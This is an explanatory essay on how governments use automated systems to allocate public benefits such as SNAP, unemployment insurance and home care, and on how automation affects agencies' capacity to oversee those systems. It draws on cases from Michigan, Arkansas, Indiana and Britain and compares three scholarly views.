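# How automated allocation of public benefits affects governments' capacity to oversee it

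## How automated systems allocate public help and what overseeing them requires

Governments in many countries use software to allocate public benefits and services. These allocation systems decide, or help officials decide, who gets a benefit, how much they get, or whose claim an official will check. Some apply a simple income limit, while others estimate a risk from thousands of past cases. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight from two American advocacy organisations, lists several reasons agencies buy them: lower programme costs, less data entry for staff, better service to the public, fraud prevention and more uniform decisions.

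Governments used automated systems to check welfare claims before the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a Dutch system from the mid-2000s that looked for welfare fraud by comparing a household's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. In the United States, adoption has sped up since 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act changed how the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, often called food stamps) is funded. The federal government used to pay the full cost of the benefits. Under the new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost, and the national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. States are now spending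 millions of dollars on AI systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes these systems as untested.

### Where software enters a claim

Agencies can use software at four points in handling a claim. One is eligibility, where the software compares facts about a person with the conditions in the law. The OECD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence in social security* describes a cloud platform in Catalonia that works out who qualifies for help with energy costs, partly by improving how public bodies share data. Some agencies have gone further by linking their databases, adjusting benefits when the data change and, in some cases, enrolling people who never applied. The OECD's *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage* traces this development across rich countries.

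Once a person qualifies for help, somebody has to decide how much they get. Many programmes use a points system. An assessor records what a disabled person can and cannot do, software adds up the answers, and the total determines the hours of home care. Arkansas is one state that has used software to set those hours.

An agency has to rank people when more qualify than it can help. Homelessness services in North America increasingly use models that estimate how vulnerable each client is, and they offer housing first to the people with the highest scores. Who gets housing also depends on how the agency divides the places. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) set aside the accuracy of the scores and compare two ways of dividing scarce places among groups. Under strict ranking, the agency serves the top group in full, then the next, until too few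 places remain for a whole group. Members of that group have an equal chance at the remaining places, and everyone ranked below them gets nothing. Under weighting, each group receives a fixed share of the places.

Suppose a city has 40 places for 100 homeless people, of whom 20 are at high risk, 30 at middle risk and 50 at low risk. Strict ranking would house all of the high-risk group, 20 people from the middle group and none from the low-risk group. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent would give the three groups 20, 12 and 8 places. If the city had only 20 places, strict ranking would still house the entire high-risk group, but the middle group's chance would fall from two in three to zero. With the weights, everyone's chance would halve.

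Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking, the ratio between two populations' chances of getting a place can grow without limit as places become scarce. This can happen even if the agency treats everyone within a risk group alike, because people of different races or incomes are often spread unevenly across the groups. Because the disparity comes from the cut-off and the budget, an auditor who checked only whether each score was sound would miss it.

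The remaining use is choosing which claims to investigate. Nevada's SNAP system assigns risk scores to potential errors so that staff can first review the cases most likely to contain them, and Britain's welfare ministry has used a model to flag suspicious requests for benefit advances. A flag does not determine whether someone is entitled to benefits. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have all said that their tools assist the caseworkers who handle individual claims and do not replace them in making decisions. A claimant may still have to wait for money during the check.

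### Three kinds of software, and what a checker needs to see

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote, such as that a household of three qualifies if it earns less than a certain amount. The same facts always give the same answer, and a checker who has the law, the rules as programmed and the facts of the case can retrace every step by hand. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that programmers can mistranslate the law into code, and that the system will process bad data that a human clerk might have spotted. A coding mistake also affects every claimant in the same position, so the checker needs test cases with known answers and a log of who changed which rule and when, as well as the individual file.

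Developers build a predictive model from past cases with known outcomes, such as claims that investigators later found to be overpaid, instead of writing its conditions themselves. A training procedure adjusts the weight of each factor until the model's scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new claim, the model estimates how likely the outcome is, and the agency picks the score above which a claim gets a flag. Retracing a single score tells a checker little, since a claim with a 20 percent risk of overpayment may well be correct. Faults show up only across many cases, so the checker needs the factors and their weights, the past cases, the threshold, and the error rates for different groups of claimants.

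The checker also needs to know what the developers trained the model to predict. In Zajko's view, knowing this often matters more than understanding how machine learning works. A model trained on past investigations learns to predict where investigators found errors, which partly reflects where they looked. The definition of an error also matters. SNAP's main error rate covers overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible families who were wrongly refused benefits. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake interviewed, pointed out that a state could improve its rate while an eligible family still goes without grocery money.

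A language model is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text in response to its input. An agency might use one to answer claimants' questions or summarise a file. The output comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, the same question can produce different answers, and a fluent answer can be false. To check such a system, a person needs records of its inputs and outputs, the law and documents to compare them with, and the results of repeated tests in different wordings and in the languages claimants speak. Mistakes can harm claimants even when the software decides nothing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that a claimant who follows wrong advice from a chatbot may lose a benefit or face an accusation of fraud.

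Real products mix these kinds. Michigan's SNAP tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, combines AI with rule-based indicators. The label "AI" alone reveals little about how a system works because, as Zajko observes, officials and scholars often apply it to quite simple automation. Anyone checking a system first has to find out which parts are rules and which are learned.

Rules and machine learning are still the approaches governments use most, and generative AI, which includes language models, is still rare, according to *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, a summary of a 2025 OECD review published by AOC, a Catalan public body. The review covered all kinds of government work and did not count benefit systems separately. For social protection, the OECD's *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025)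 lists client support, back-office processing and fraud detection as the common uses of AI.

The American purchases of 2026 fit that pattern. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million to apply data analytics and machine learning to SNAP eligibility decisions, and West Virginia has bought the same risk-scoring product as Nevada. Conversational software has spread mainly for tasks around the eligibility decision. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes a Californian health plan whose AI program has made more than 800,000 calls, many to remind members to renew their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. County officials still verify and process the applications. Advocates interviewed for Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards around any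 of these uses.

### What a flag is worth

Figures about predictive models mislead easily, as an invented example shows. An agency has 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 (3 percent) are wrong, and a model flags 5,000 for a check. A random draw of 5,000 claims would include about 150 wrong ones. The model is three times as accurate as random choice, so 450 of its 5,000 flags are right.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
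|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 450 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,550 | 92,450 | 97,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Here it is 450 out of 5,000, or 9 percent. The other 4,550 flags are false positives, meaning correct claims that the model flags as wrong. The model also misses 2,550 of the 3,000 wrong claims.

Supporters and critics of the model could both cite this table accurately. Staff who follow the model find one error for every 11 claims they open, compared with one in 33 for random checks, but about ten of those 11 claims are correct. A vendor could also advertise an accuracy of 92.9 percent, since the model sorts 92,900 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 97 percent.

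Precision is this low largely because errors are rare. If 30 percent of the claims were wrong and the model kept its threefold advantage, nine in ten flags would be right. Whether 9 percent is acceptable depends on what the agency does after a flag. If a clerk glances at the file and closes it, most claimants will never notice. If the agency stops payment until it finishes checking, 4,550 claimants go without money it owes them.

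An agency that opens only flagged claims never sees the wrong claims that went unflagged. To estimate how many there are, it would have to check a random sample of unflagged claims. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about 27 wrong ones.

The figures that states have given for their SNAP tools are not enough to fill in a table like this. David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports his statement that the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. In Nevada, the vendor, SAS, reported that its system helped caseworkers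 find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months, and the state has said that no wrongful denials or delays resulted. Dollar totals like these measure hits, or possible hits in Michigan's case, but not precision or the number of errors missed.

### What oversight takes

Oversight capacity is the ability of a public body to learn what a system does, judge whether it is right, and change or stop it. Learning what the system does requires information. Judging it requires skill, time and independence. Changing or stopping it requires legal authority and a workable alternative for when the software is switched off. All six appear in the recommendations of Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, who drew on a workshop with officials, advocates, technical experts and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that research does not yet show which forms of oversight or training work best in a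 benefits office, so the six are better understood as requirements whose absence does damage than as a proven method of oversight.

Oversight requires information, expertise, time and legal powers, and lacking any one of them can make the others ineffective. Reviewers need to see which factors produced an output, how much each counted, where the system is known to fail, and the data as the claimant entered them. Agencies sometimes withhold such material as a vendor's intellectual property, and then even an expert with plenty of time and full legal powers can only guess how the system produced its output. Full disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it cannot interpret it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite experiments in which people who worked with an algorithm struggled to judge its scores even after training.

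Reviewers need enough time to check each flagged claim. If a proper review takes half an hour, the 5,000 flags in the invented example need 2,500 hours of work. An agency that sets aside only 500 hours leaves six minutes per claim, so even well-trained, well-informed reviewers will mostly have to accept the model's output without a proper check. The public may also have too little time, since a standard 30-day comment period may be far too short to assess a system that took years to develop.

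A body can have all of this and still lack independence. The engineers who know a system best often work for the company that sells it, so Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to have technical advice from elsewhere. Financial pressure can also bias an agency's judgement. Florida's SNAP error rate of 12.97 percent could cost the state $1 billion under the new rules, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Such an agency has a strong reason to welcome a tool that is supposed to lower the rate, and less reason to look for eligible people the tool has harmed.

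Agencies differ in how much they let reviewers override a system's mistakes, meaning make a decision that departs from its recommendation. A worker who disagrees with a care assessment might be free to set a new level of care, or might only be able to adjust the result by a fixed margin. In the second case, she may know the result is wrong but be unable to correct it.

A manual alternative matters most when the automated system has already failed. Suppose an agency discovers a serious fault and has full legal power to shut the system down, but the staff who once processed claims by hand have left and payments are due next week. The agency will probably keep the faulty system running, because stopping it would leave everyone without money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore ask agencies to keep a human-only process that staff can move to efficiently. They also suggest that agencies consider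 presuming claimants eligible when a shortage of reviewers delays decisions.

### Who does the overseeing

Oversight of benefit systems has four layers, and the six requirements are spread unevenly among them. The caseworker is closest to the claim and can compare the person's circumstances with the system's output, catching an absurd result before it does harm. But caseworkers see one case at a time and seldom have authority over the system itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban imagine software that regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care. Caseworkers could keep correcting individual assessments indefinitely, and the software would still have the fault.

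The agency is responsible for removing the fault. Its managers and technical staff can look across all cases, and they can change the system or stop using it. They can spot that thousands of notices have suddenly gone out on one issue, or that caseworkers have almost stopped overriding the software, and ask why. The agency usually has more information than anyone except the vendor. It also chose the system and has to defend that choice.

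Claimants and the courts form another layer of oversight. Claimants know facts that no official knows, such as that a record in the file belongs to somebody else. In the United States, a person who loses a benefit is generally entitled to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. But contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to find out about a decision, challenge it and reverse it, can fall well short of these formal rights. Notices are often vague, many claimants have no lawyer, and hearing officers often defer to the system. A court can order an agency to change its practices, but only after somebody brings a case.

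Outside auditors and legislatures are the overseers least involved in individual claims. They do not depend on the agency for their positions and can examine a programme as a whole, though often only after it has begun. Their powers vary considerably. In August 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to Florida's government to ask what safeguards there would be and how it would choose its AI vendor, which the state budget required it to find by 1 September. Such a letter cannot compel a state agency to answer, though it can embarrass the agency.

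The layers also depend on one another for information. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights group, learned of the state's SNAP tool from Knezek's testimony to the Senate subcommittee. In late July, about four months after he testified, the group requested records to see the evidence that the tool works and to find out whether it makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people whose first language is not English. At the pace Knezek had described, the tool would have reviewed over 20,000 more cases in that time.

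## Three views of what automation does to public administration

Researchers disagree about what automated allocation systems do to the agencies that run them. Some think the software makes government more consistent and easier to check. Others think agencies that automate lose the knowledge they need to govern. A third group thinks the staff, laws and political aims around the software matter more than the software itself.

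All three views have to explain the failure of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a rule-based system that the state switched on in October 2013 to look for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS treated a mismatch between a claimant's information and an employer's records as fraud. It also averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so somebody who truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to be lying. Within two years it had accused more than 34,000 people, most of them falsely. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) puts the error rate at 85 percent in one passage and at least 90 percent in another, while *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 93 percent. Nobody in this debate defends MiDAS, but they disagree about why it failed and how typical it was.

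### Automation strengthens the state

The case for automation begins with how badly officials can do the job without it. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) likens some large decision-making systems to roulette because the result depends so much on which official gets the file. According to Ho and colleagues, American states handled nearly half of their food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. Emergencies make these problems worse. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies faced up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for their money.

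Coded rules and most predictive models, unlike language models, give two identical claims the same treatment, whoever is on duty.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that outsiders can also examine an algorithm more closely than they can a mind. They write about predictive models in hiring, college admissions and bail, so applying their argument to benefits requires some care. They start from the difficulty of proving that an official has discriminated. She may lie about her reasons, or she may not know them, because people often choose automatically and work out a justification afterwards.

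An investigator can run experiments on a model. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but anyone with access can feed it a case and see the result. Suppose a model flags the claim of a woman who has moved house three times in a year. An auditor could change the number of moves to zero, run the claim again and see whether the flag disappears, then do the same with 10,000 other claims. Nobody could test a caseworker this way. Where caseworkers can override the model, good records would also show every override.

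The investigator can also examine which outcome the developers chose to predict, which facts about people they made available to the model, and how they trained it, including which past cases they used. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination in the model's scores must come from these choices. On their account, any gap between groups that remains after accounting for these choices reflects differences in the groups' lives, such as worse schools. An outsider with the same data could train a rival model. If it predicted much better, the original developers would have either done poor work or skewed the model on purpose.

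Building a model also forces an agency to specify what it wants to find. A manager can tell staff to look for "problem claims" without defining the term, but a developer has to know whether the model should predict deliberate fraud, honest mistakes or large overpayments. The public can then debate that choice. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) treats this specificity as the main reason algorithms can help reveal discrimination, but accepts that algorithms as people now use them can make discrimination more likely.

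These experiments show what a model does, but not whether it is right. A benefits agency learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Kleinberg and colleagues say that researchers have given this problem little attention.

Supporters also argue that if software clears the simple claims, caseworkers can spend longer on the difficult ones. Even Calo and Citron grant that this could happen in theory. Ho and colleagues think that AI, properly implemented, could cut waiting times from months to days. They want it to help civil servants, and they reject the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency's approach of combining mass layoffs with untested AI. Coglianese (2021) goes further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggesting that the responsible use of machine learning might serve both expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current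 arrangements do.

The strongest objection is that investigators can examine only what an agency has kept and will share. Calo and Citron describe earlier benefit systems that lacked the audit trails needed to reconstruct a decision. Idaho's health agency would not tell lawyers why its formula had cut disabled people's care, because the formula was a "trade secret". Consistency can also do harm, since software spreads a bias as widely as a coding mistake.

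Kleinberg and colleagues largely agree. They warn that discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now if nobody regulates how developers build algorithms. They would require developers to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for inspection.

Ho and colleagues would make testing a legal duty, as part of the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees before government takes a benefit away. Since the Supreme Court decided *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, American judges have weighed the risk that a procedure will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. An agency cannot know whether its officials or its software pose the greater risk until it measures both. Ho and colleagues think this is feasible because the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, has evaluated its telephone help lines while adding machine assistance to them.

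On this account, MiDAS failed because the agency deployed it without testing it. That is a reasonable reply, but it supports only the more modest claim that software strengthens an agency if somebody makes the agency test it. Ho and colleagues themselves report that rigorous evaluation of the states' new AI tools is badly lacking.

### Automation weakens the state

Calo and Citron, two American law professors, begin by asking why agencies have power. The United States Constitution gives all legislative powers to Congress, yet agencies write binding rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. Courts have accepted this because a few hundred legislators cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy, keep up with changes in each and deal with every exception. An agency can build expertise in its field, respond as conditions change and use discretion, the room to decide a case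 on its particular facts.

Calo and Citron argue that agencies give up their expertise and discretion when they automate as they do now. Officials adopt systems they do not understand. Once the rules are in code, those officials cannot make exceptions for unusual cases or easily adjust the rules when circumstances change. An agency without expertise or discretion has lost the reason for its power, and Congress could just as well hire the software company directly.

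This argument goes beyond the usual complaint that automated decisions deny people a fair hearing, because an agency could give every claimant a clear notice and a proper appeal and still have lost the expertise that justified its authority. Calo and Citron also distinguish their argument from the long debate about outsourcing. A contractor who takes over a public task can still know the subject, give reasons and adapt, but Calo and Citron worry that nobody may be doing these things when software takes over.

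Their evidence comes mainly from lawsuits. Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid received, using an interview and a 286-question survey. The state then handed the decision to an algorithm that sorted people into fixed categories. A non-profit coalition had designed the categories with statistical methods, and a vendor had turned them into software. The system recorded no foot problems for a person who had lost a foot. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked. During the trial, the algorithm's designer checked one woman's case by hand and found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed.

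Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, understood the system better than anyone except perhaps its designer. He worked out many of the faults that the agency could not explain by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help.

Cases like these suggest that an agency's loss of expertise could feed on itself. Calo and Citron do not set the process out as a loop, but their material supplies most of its steps:

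1. An agency is short of money and buys software to reduce its costs. Michigan spent about $45 million on MiDAS, and officials expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the unemployment agency's staff.
2. Experienced people leave. Those who stay no longer practise the judgments that the software makes for them, as happened when Arkansas took the decision about care hours away from its nurses.
3. Knowledge of how decisions come about moves to the people who wrote the code. The Arkansas algorithm ran to 17 pages, which a programmer then had to translate into the vendor's own software.
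4. The software makes mistakes, and fewer people inside the agency are able or willing to look for them. Michigan's agency made no effort to check the fraud findings. Idaho's agency knew that it needed to recalculate its care formula and did not do so.
5. Repairs, lawsuits and refunds consume the money that automation was meant to save. Michigan promised $21 million in refunds.
6. The agency now has less money and less knowledge. It has fewer people who could question a vendor's promises or run the programme by hand, so it buys more software, and the process begins again.

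The evidence is better for the separate steps than for the whole loop. The examples come from different states, and none shows a single agency going through every step. The second step depends on skills fading when people stop using them, which no one measured in the lawsuits. For the last step, Calo and Citron show only that governments kept automating after earlier failures. New York, for instance, was still using the algorithm from the Arkansas case when they wrote.

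A defender of automation could reply that lawsuits are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because nobody sues over a system that works. There is also evidence that expertise does not simply move to vendors. The 2020 report *Government by Algorithm*, by Engstrom, Ho and others, found that federal agencies had built 53 percent of their AI applications themselves.

Calo and Citron accept that the systems challenged in court are presumably among the worst, but they think many similar failures may have gone unnoticed. Idaho's case gives them a partial answer on in-house development, because it shows that writing software in-house does not guarantee that anyone in the agency understands it. The state's health agency built its own formula, yet when lawyers questioned its employees under oath, each said that someone else was responsible.

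Coglianese and David Lehr object to the constitutional part of the argument. When Congress delegates power, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr reason that a machine learning system will always have one, since developers must give it a goal. Calo and Citron doubt that a quantity to maximise is anything like guidance for a public official. They add that passing the legal test for delegation does not show that the reasons for delegating still hold. This second point seems right, but it applies fully only where software has replaced the official's judgment. An agency that keeps people who can explain and change its system still has much of what Congress relied on when it delegated power.

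Calo and Citron think agencies should still use technology, but should choose tools that add to their expertise, such as a model that forecasts a policy's effects while officials still decide what to do. They blame much of the rush to automate on legislatures that severely underfunded agencies. They accept that officials could in principle become experts in their own systems, but after two decades of failures they are sceptical that this will happen.

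### Institutions decide the outcome

Zajko thinks critics often blame artificial intelligence for things welfare agencies did long before it existed. Officials have always suspected some claimants of cheating. They have tried for centuries to separate the deserving poor from the undeserving, and they made opaque decisions on paper too. Some of the statistical methods behind today's predictive models came out of the same concerns. Around 1900, eugenicists in England used correlation and regression to argue that the lower classes were biologically inferior.

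In the Netherlands, the political push against welfare fraud came before the technology. The government began cutting back welfare and paying more attention to fraud in the 1980s. It later passed much of the responsibility for fighting fraud to local authorities, and political pressure grew after several incidents involving people from immigrant backgrounds. By 2019, researchers had found that fraud investigation was a major use of data analytics in the Dutch public sector. In Zajko's account, officials adopted the new tools because the tools suited a job the state had already decided to do.

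Calo and Citron's own article gives some support to this view. They note that the legal scholar Paul Schwartz wrote about computers in family aid and child welfare enforcement in 1991, and that his cases almost exactly match those in a well-known 2017 book on automation. If the same harms appear with such different generations of technology, the technology may not be their main cause.

Carney makes a similar argument about Australia in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023). Early computer systems made the country's benefits agency more efficient, and they guarded against serious errors as the agency lost many experienced staff. Carney blames Robodebt, a scheme that used unlawful calculations to claim debts from benefit recipients, on bad governance and a rush to digitise.

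The chapter also compares how countries use models that predict who will be unemployed for a long time. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers can consult the prediction but make the final decision themselves. Australian caseworkers have had little scope to depart from it. The consequences of a high-risk label also differ. It might give a jobseeker access to voluntary training or push her into a compulsory programme with penalties for missing it. A study of a Flemish model found that people born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to receive a high-risk label wrongly. That mistake is much more serious if the label leads to sanctions than if it leads to an offer of help. Carney compares the systems' designs, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of their results.

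Two American states responded differently to a federal requirement to automate checks on the hours worked by paid carers for disabled people on Medicaid. Arkansas chose an inflexible app with optional location tracking, and a carer who left the property to run an errand could trigger a breach. Virginia used an exemption, which Arkansas had neglected to take up, for people who organised their own care.

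*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a preprint, compares six county and state systems to try to identify which institutional condition matters most. Dedyaev concludes that a system's direction depends above all on who bears the cost of its errors. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people it could help avoid homelessness. If the model is wrong, the county spends money on somebody who would have kept their home anyway. When MiDAS was wrong, the claimant faced a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

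Dedyaev also thinks systems slide from supporting people towards controlling them more easily than they move back, which he compares to a ratchet. An agency can report recovered money and detected fraud in this year's budget, but it struggles to count the people who did not become homeless. A sympathetic official can soften a rule for one person, but a coded rule stays strict until somebody rewrites it. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described this shift of discretion from frontline staff to system designers. Requiring a human to review the output may not help much, since Green's survey of 41 such policies found that the review often fails to provide real control.

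Reversing automation usually takes a court ruling, a new law or a public scandal. According to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision activated MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

Comparing Los Angeles with Michigan cannot show that institutions alone made the difference, because the two systems differed in technology as well as in who bore the consequences of mistakes. Dedyaev presents them as the same class of predictive model with opposite results, but according to Calo and Citron, Michigan's MiDAS applied matching rules and an averaging formula. Six cases can illustrate a ratchet, but they provide little evidence of how often systems drift this way.

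Calo and Citron's argument makes it harder to treat staffing and expertise as background conditions that determine what software does, because software can change them. An agency might have enough skilled people when it buys a system and too few five years later because it bought the system. Some of the harms may also be new. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) separates worries that earlier technologies also raised, such as error, bias and dependence on suppliers, from worries more specific to AI. The AI worries include models that infer private facts from large amounts of data and models too opaque to give the reasons that a democracy expects.

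Writers who stress institutions concede part of this. Zajko accepts that machine learning brings some new capabilities, which help explain why fraud investigators want it, but he thinks the familiar problems of welfare deserve more concern. Carney accepts that risk rises when software moves from recognising patterns to sorting people into categories, and rises again when it predicts their behaviour. Dedyaev counts the rigidity of code among the causes of his ratchet.

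After these concessions, the claim is that institutions determine most of the outcome and technology some of it. That is plausible but harder to test, because supporters can credit any success to good institutions, or blame any failure on bad ones, after the fact. The claim becomes useful when its supporters name the decisive condition in advance, as Dedyaev does with the cost of errors.

### Seven questions that separate the views

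The three camps would recommend some of the same things, and nearly everyone in them would be satisfied with a well-tested system in a well-staffed agency. Ho and colleagues want agencies to evaluate their software. Calo and Citron want tools that add to officials' expertise. Haim wants agencies to design how people and algorithms work together, because a rule requiring human involvement doesn't specify what the human does.

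The three camps disagree about whether agencies gain oversight capacity by automating, lose it, or need it before they start. The evidence bears on seven narrower questions, and the answers need not all favour the same camp. For example, automation could save money and also leave staff less skilled. Some of the predictions below come directly from the writers above, and others follow from their premises.

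| Question | If automation strengthens the state | If automation weakens the state | If institutions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does automation save money and direct help better? | Yes. Backlogs shrink, and better predictions get scarce help to the people who need it most. | Repairs, refunds and lawsuits eat up the savings, and errors send help to the wrong people. | An agency that wants to cut spending will report savings. Help improves only where the agency sets out to find people in need. |
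| Do caseworkers keep their skills? | Yes. Software takes the routine claims, and staff get more practice with hard ones. | No. Staff stop making judgments, and new recruits never learn to make them. | They do where managers keep enough staff and give caseworkers the final say. |
| Do staff who review a system's output catch its errors? | They can, and records of their overrides show managers where review works. | Seldom, because they defer to results that they cannot explain. | Reviewers catch errors if they have time and authority, and if the agency pays for the mistakes they miss. |
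| Do agencies still control the rules their software applies? | More firmly than before, since they must state their aims precisely and can test the results. | Less and less. Programmers and vendors end up making policy. | Control depends on contracts, technical staff and the law on making rules. |
| Can claimants and courts correct a faulty system? | Yes. They can rerun decisions, and one correction helps everyone in the same position. | Only after long and costly lawsuits, since nobody can explain the decisions. | Good appeal procedures catch faults early. Without them, correction takes a court order, a new law or a scandal. |
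| Can auditors, parliaments and public registers check these systems? | Yes, if the law makes agencies store their data and models and open them to inspection. | Mostly not, because of trade secrecy and because agencies cannot explain their own systems. | They can where they have real powers and where politicians want to know the answer. |
| Does automation lower public trust, and what does that do to oversight? | Faster and more accurate service raises trust, which makes it easier to fund and improve the agency. | Trust falls as failures accumulate, and a discredited agency finds it harder to rebuild its expertise. | Trust follows how the agency treats people, with or without software. A scandal can damage trust and still bring about reform. |

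## Whether automation saves money and directs help better

An allocation system pays for itself if the public is better off with it than with what the agency would have done otherwise. Agencies usually publish the value of the errors they found instead, as Michigan and Nevada did with their SNAP tools. The net saving is that value minus several costs, some of which don't appear in the agency's accounts.

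### What a full account includes

Take the invented agency from earlier, whose model flagged 5,000 claims and was right about 450 of them. Suppose the agency saves £1,000 on each wrong claim it corrects. Checking a claim takes a clerk half an hour, and it takes the claimant four hours to find and send the documents. With some more made-up prices, a year's account looks like this:

| Item | Working | Amount |
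|---|---|---|
| Money saved | 450 claims at £1,000 | +£450,000 |
| Building the software | £500,000 spread over five years | −£100,000 |
| Running it | Licences, data and maintenance | −£50,000 |
| Staff review | 2,500 hours at £30 | −£75,000 |
| Appeals and repair | 200 disputes at £300 | −£60,000 |
| Claimants' time | 20,000 hours at £10 | −£200,000 |
| Net result | | −£35,000 |

The agency could truthfully announce that it had saved £450,000, although its own accounts would show a gain of £165,000. Counting claimants' time turns that gain into a loss of £35,000.

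The model can still be a reasonable purchase because it reduces the agency's loss. Without it, the agency could check 5,000 claims at random and find about 150 wrong ones. It would spend nothing on software, but if other costs stayed the same it would lose £185,000. The model improves that result by £150,000 a year, though checking on this scale still costs more than it recovers. How to choose claims and how many to check are separate decisions, and a single savings figure combines their effects.

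Even the cost of the software can be unknown. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has no estimate of what it cost to develop and run its model for benefit advances, which saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years. Repair costs are also easy to miss because they come late. Michigan paid refunds for MiDAS years after it had switched the system on.

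Agencies can also pay people too little. DWP estimates that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025-26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP publishes this figure separately from its fraud and error statistics. A system that checked only for overpayments could appear successful without reducing the amount claimants miss out on.

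Figures for money saved can be wrong. If an eligible family loses its benefit, spending falls, and in the budget this looks the same as stopping a fraudulent claim.

### Indiana's falling caseload

Indiana shows how large this problem can be. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, with a group of companies led by IBM to process welfare applications. Claimants who had dealt with a caseworker in their county office now applied online or by telephone, sent their documents to a central office, and spoke to whichever call-centre worker picked up. The system automated the help that caseworkers used to give, and made no predictions about claimants.

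The state began switching counties to the new process in October 2007, stopped after reaching about two-thirds of them, and cancelled the contract in 2009. Because counties switched at different times and some never did, economists could compare enrolment across them. A recession would push up claims in counties with and without the new process, so a gap that opened after the switch probably came from the process.

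Linked records on nearly three million recipients show that a year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in SNAP, 24 percent in cash assistance for poor families and 4 percent in Medicaid. Enrolment fell more in counties that switched early and in counties with more poverty. The falls differed between programmes largely because recertification, in which people regularly prove that they still qualify, was more of a burden in some programmes than in others.

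The new process also changed who got help. It mostly deterred less needy people from enrolling, but among people already enrolled, it mostly pushed out the more needy. The first effect roughly fits an argument economists sometimes make for paperwork, that people who don't really need a benefit won't bother to apply. A plausible reason for the second is that people who have just been evicted or lost a phone are the most likely to miss a renewal letter.

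Comparing average incomes can hide changes in who gets help. Suppose ten families with monthly incomes of $400 lose their benefits at renewal, and ten families with incomes of $1,200 give up while applying. The average income of these twenty families is $800. If that is also the average among everyone on the programme, an analyst who compared only the averages would conclude that automation had not changed who got help.

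Medicaid enrolment stayed well down after Indiana dismantled the system and brought back the old process, which should worry any agency that treats automation as a reversible experiment. The state had changed how people claimed benefits but not who was entitled to them, so much of the fall in spending probably came from eligible people no longer getting help, even though it could have been recorded as a saving.

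### Britain's Targeted Case Review

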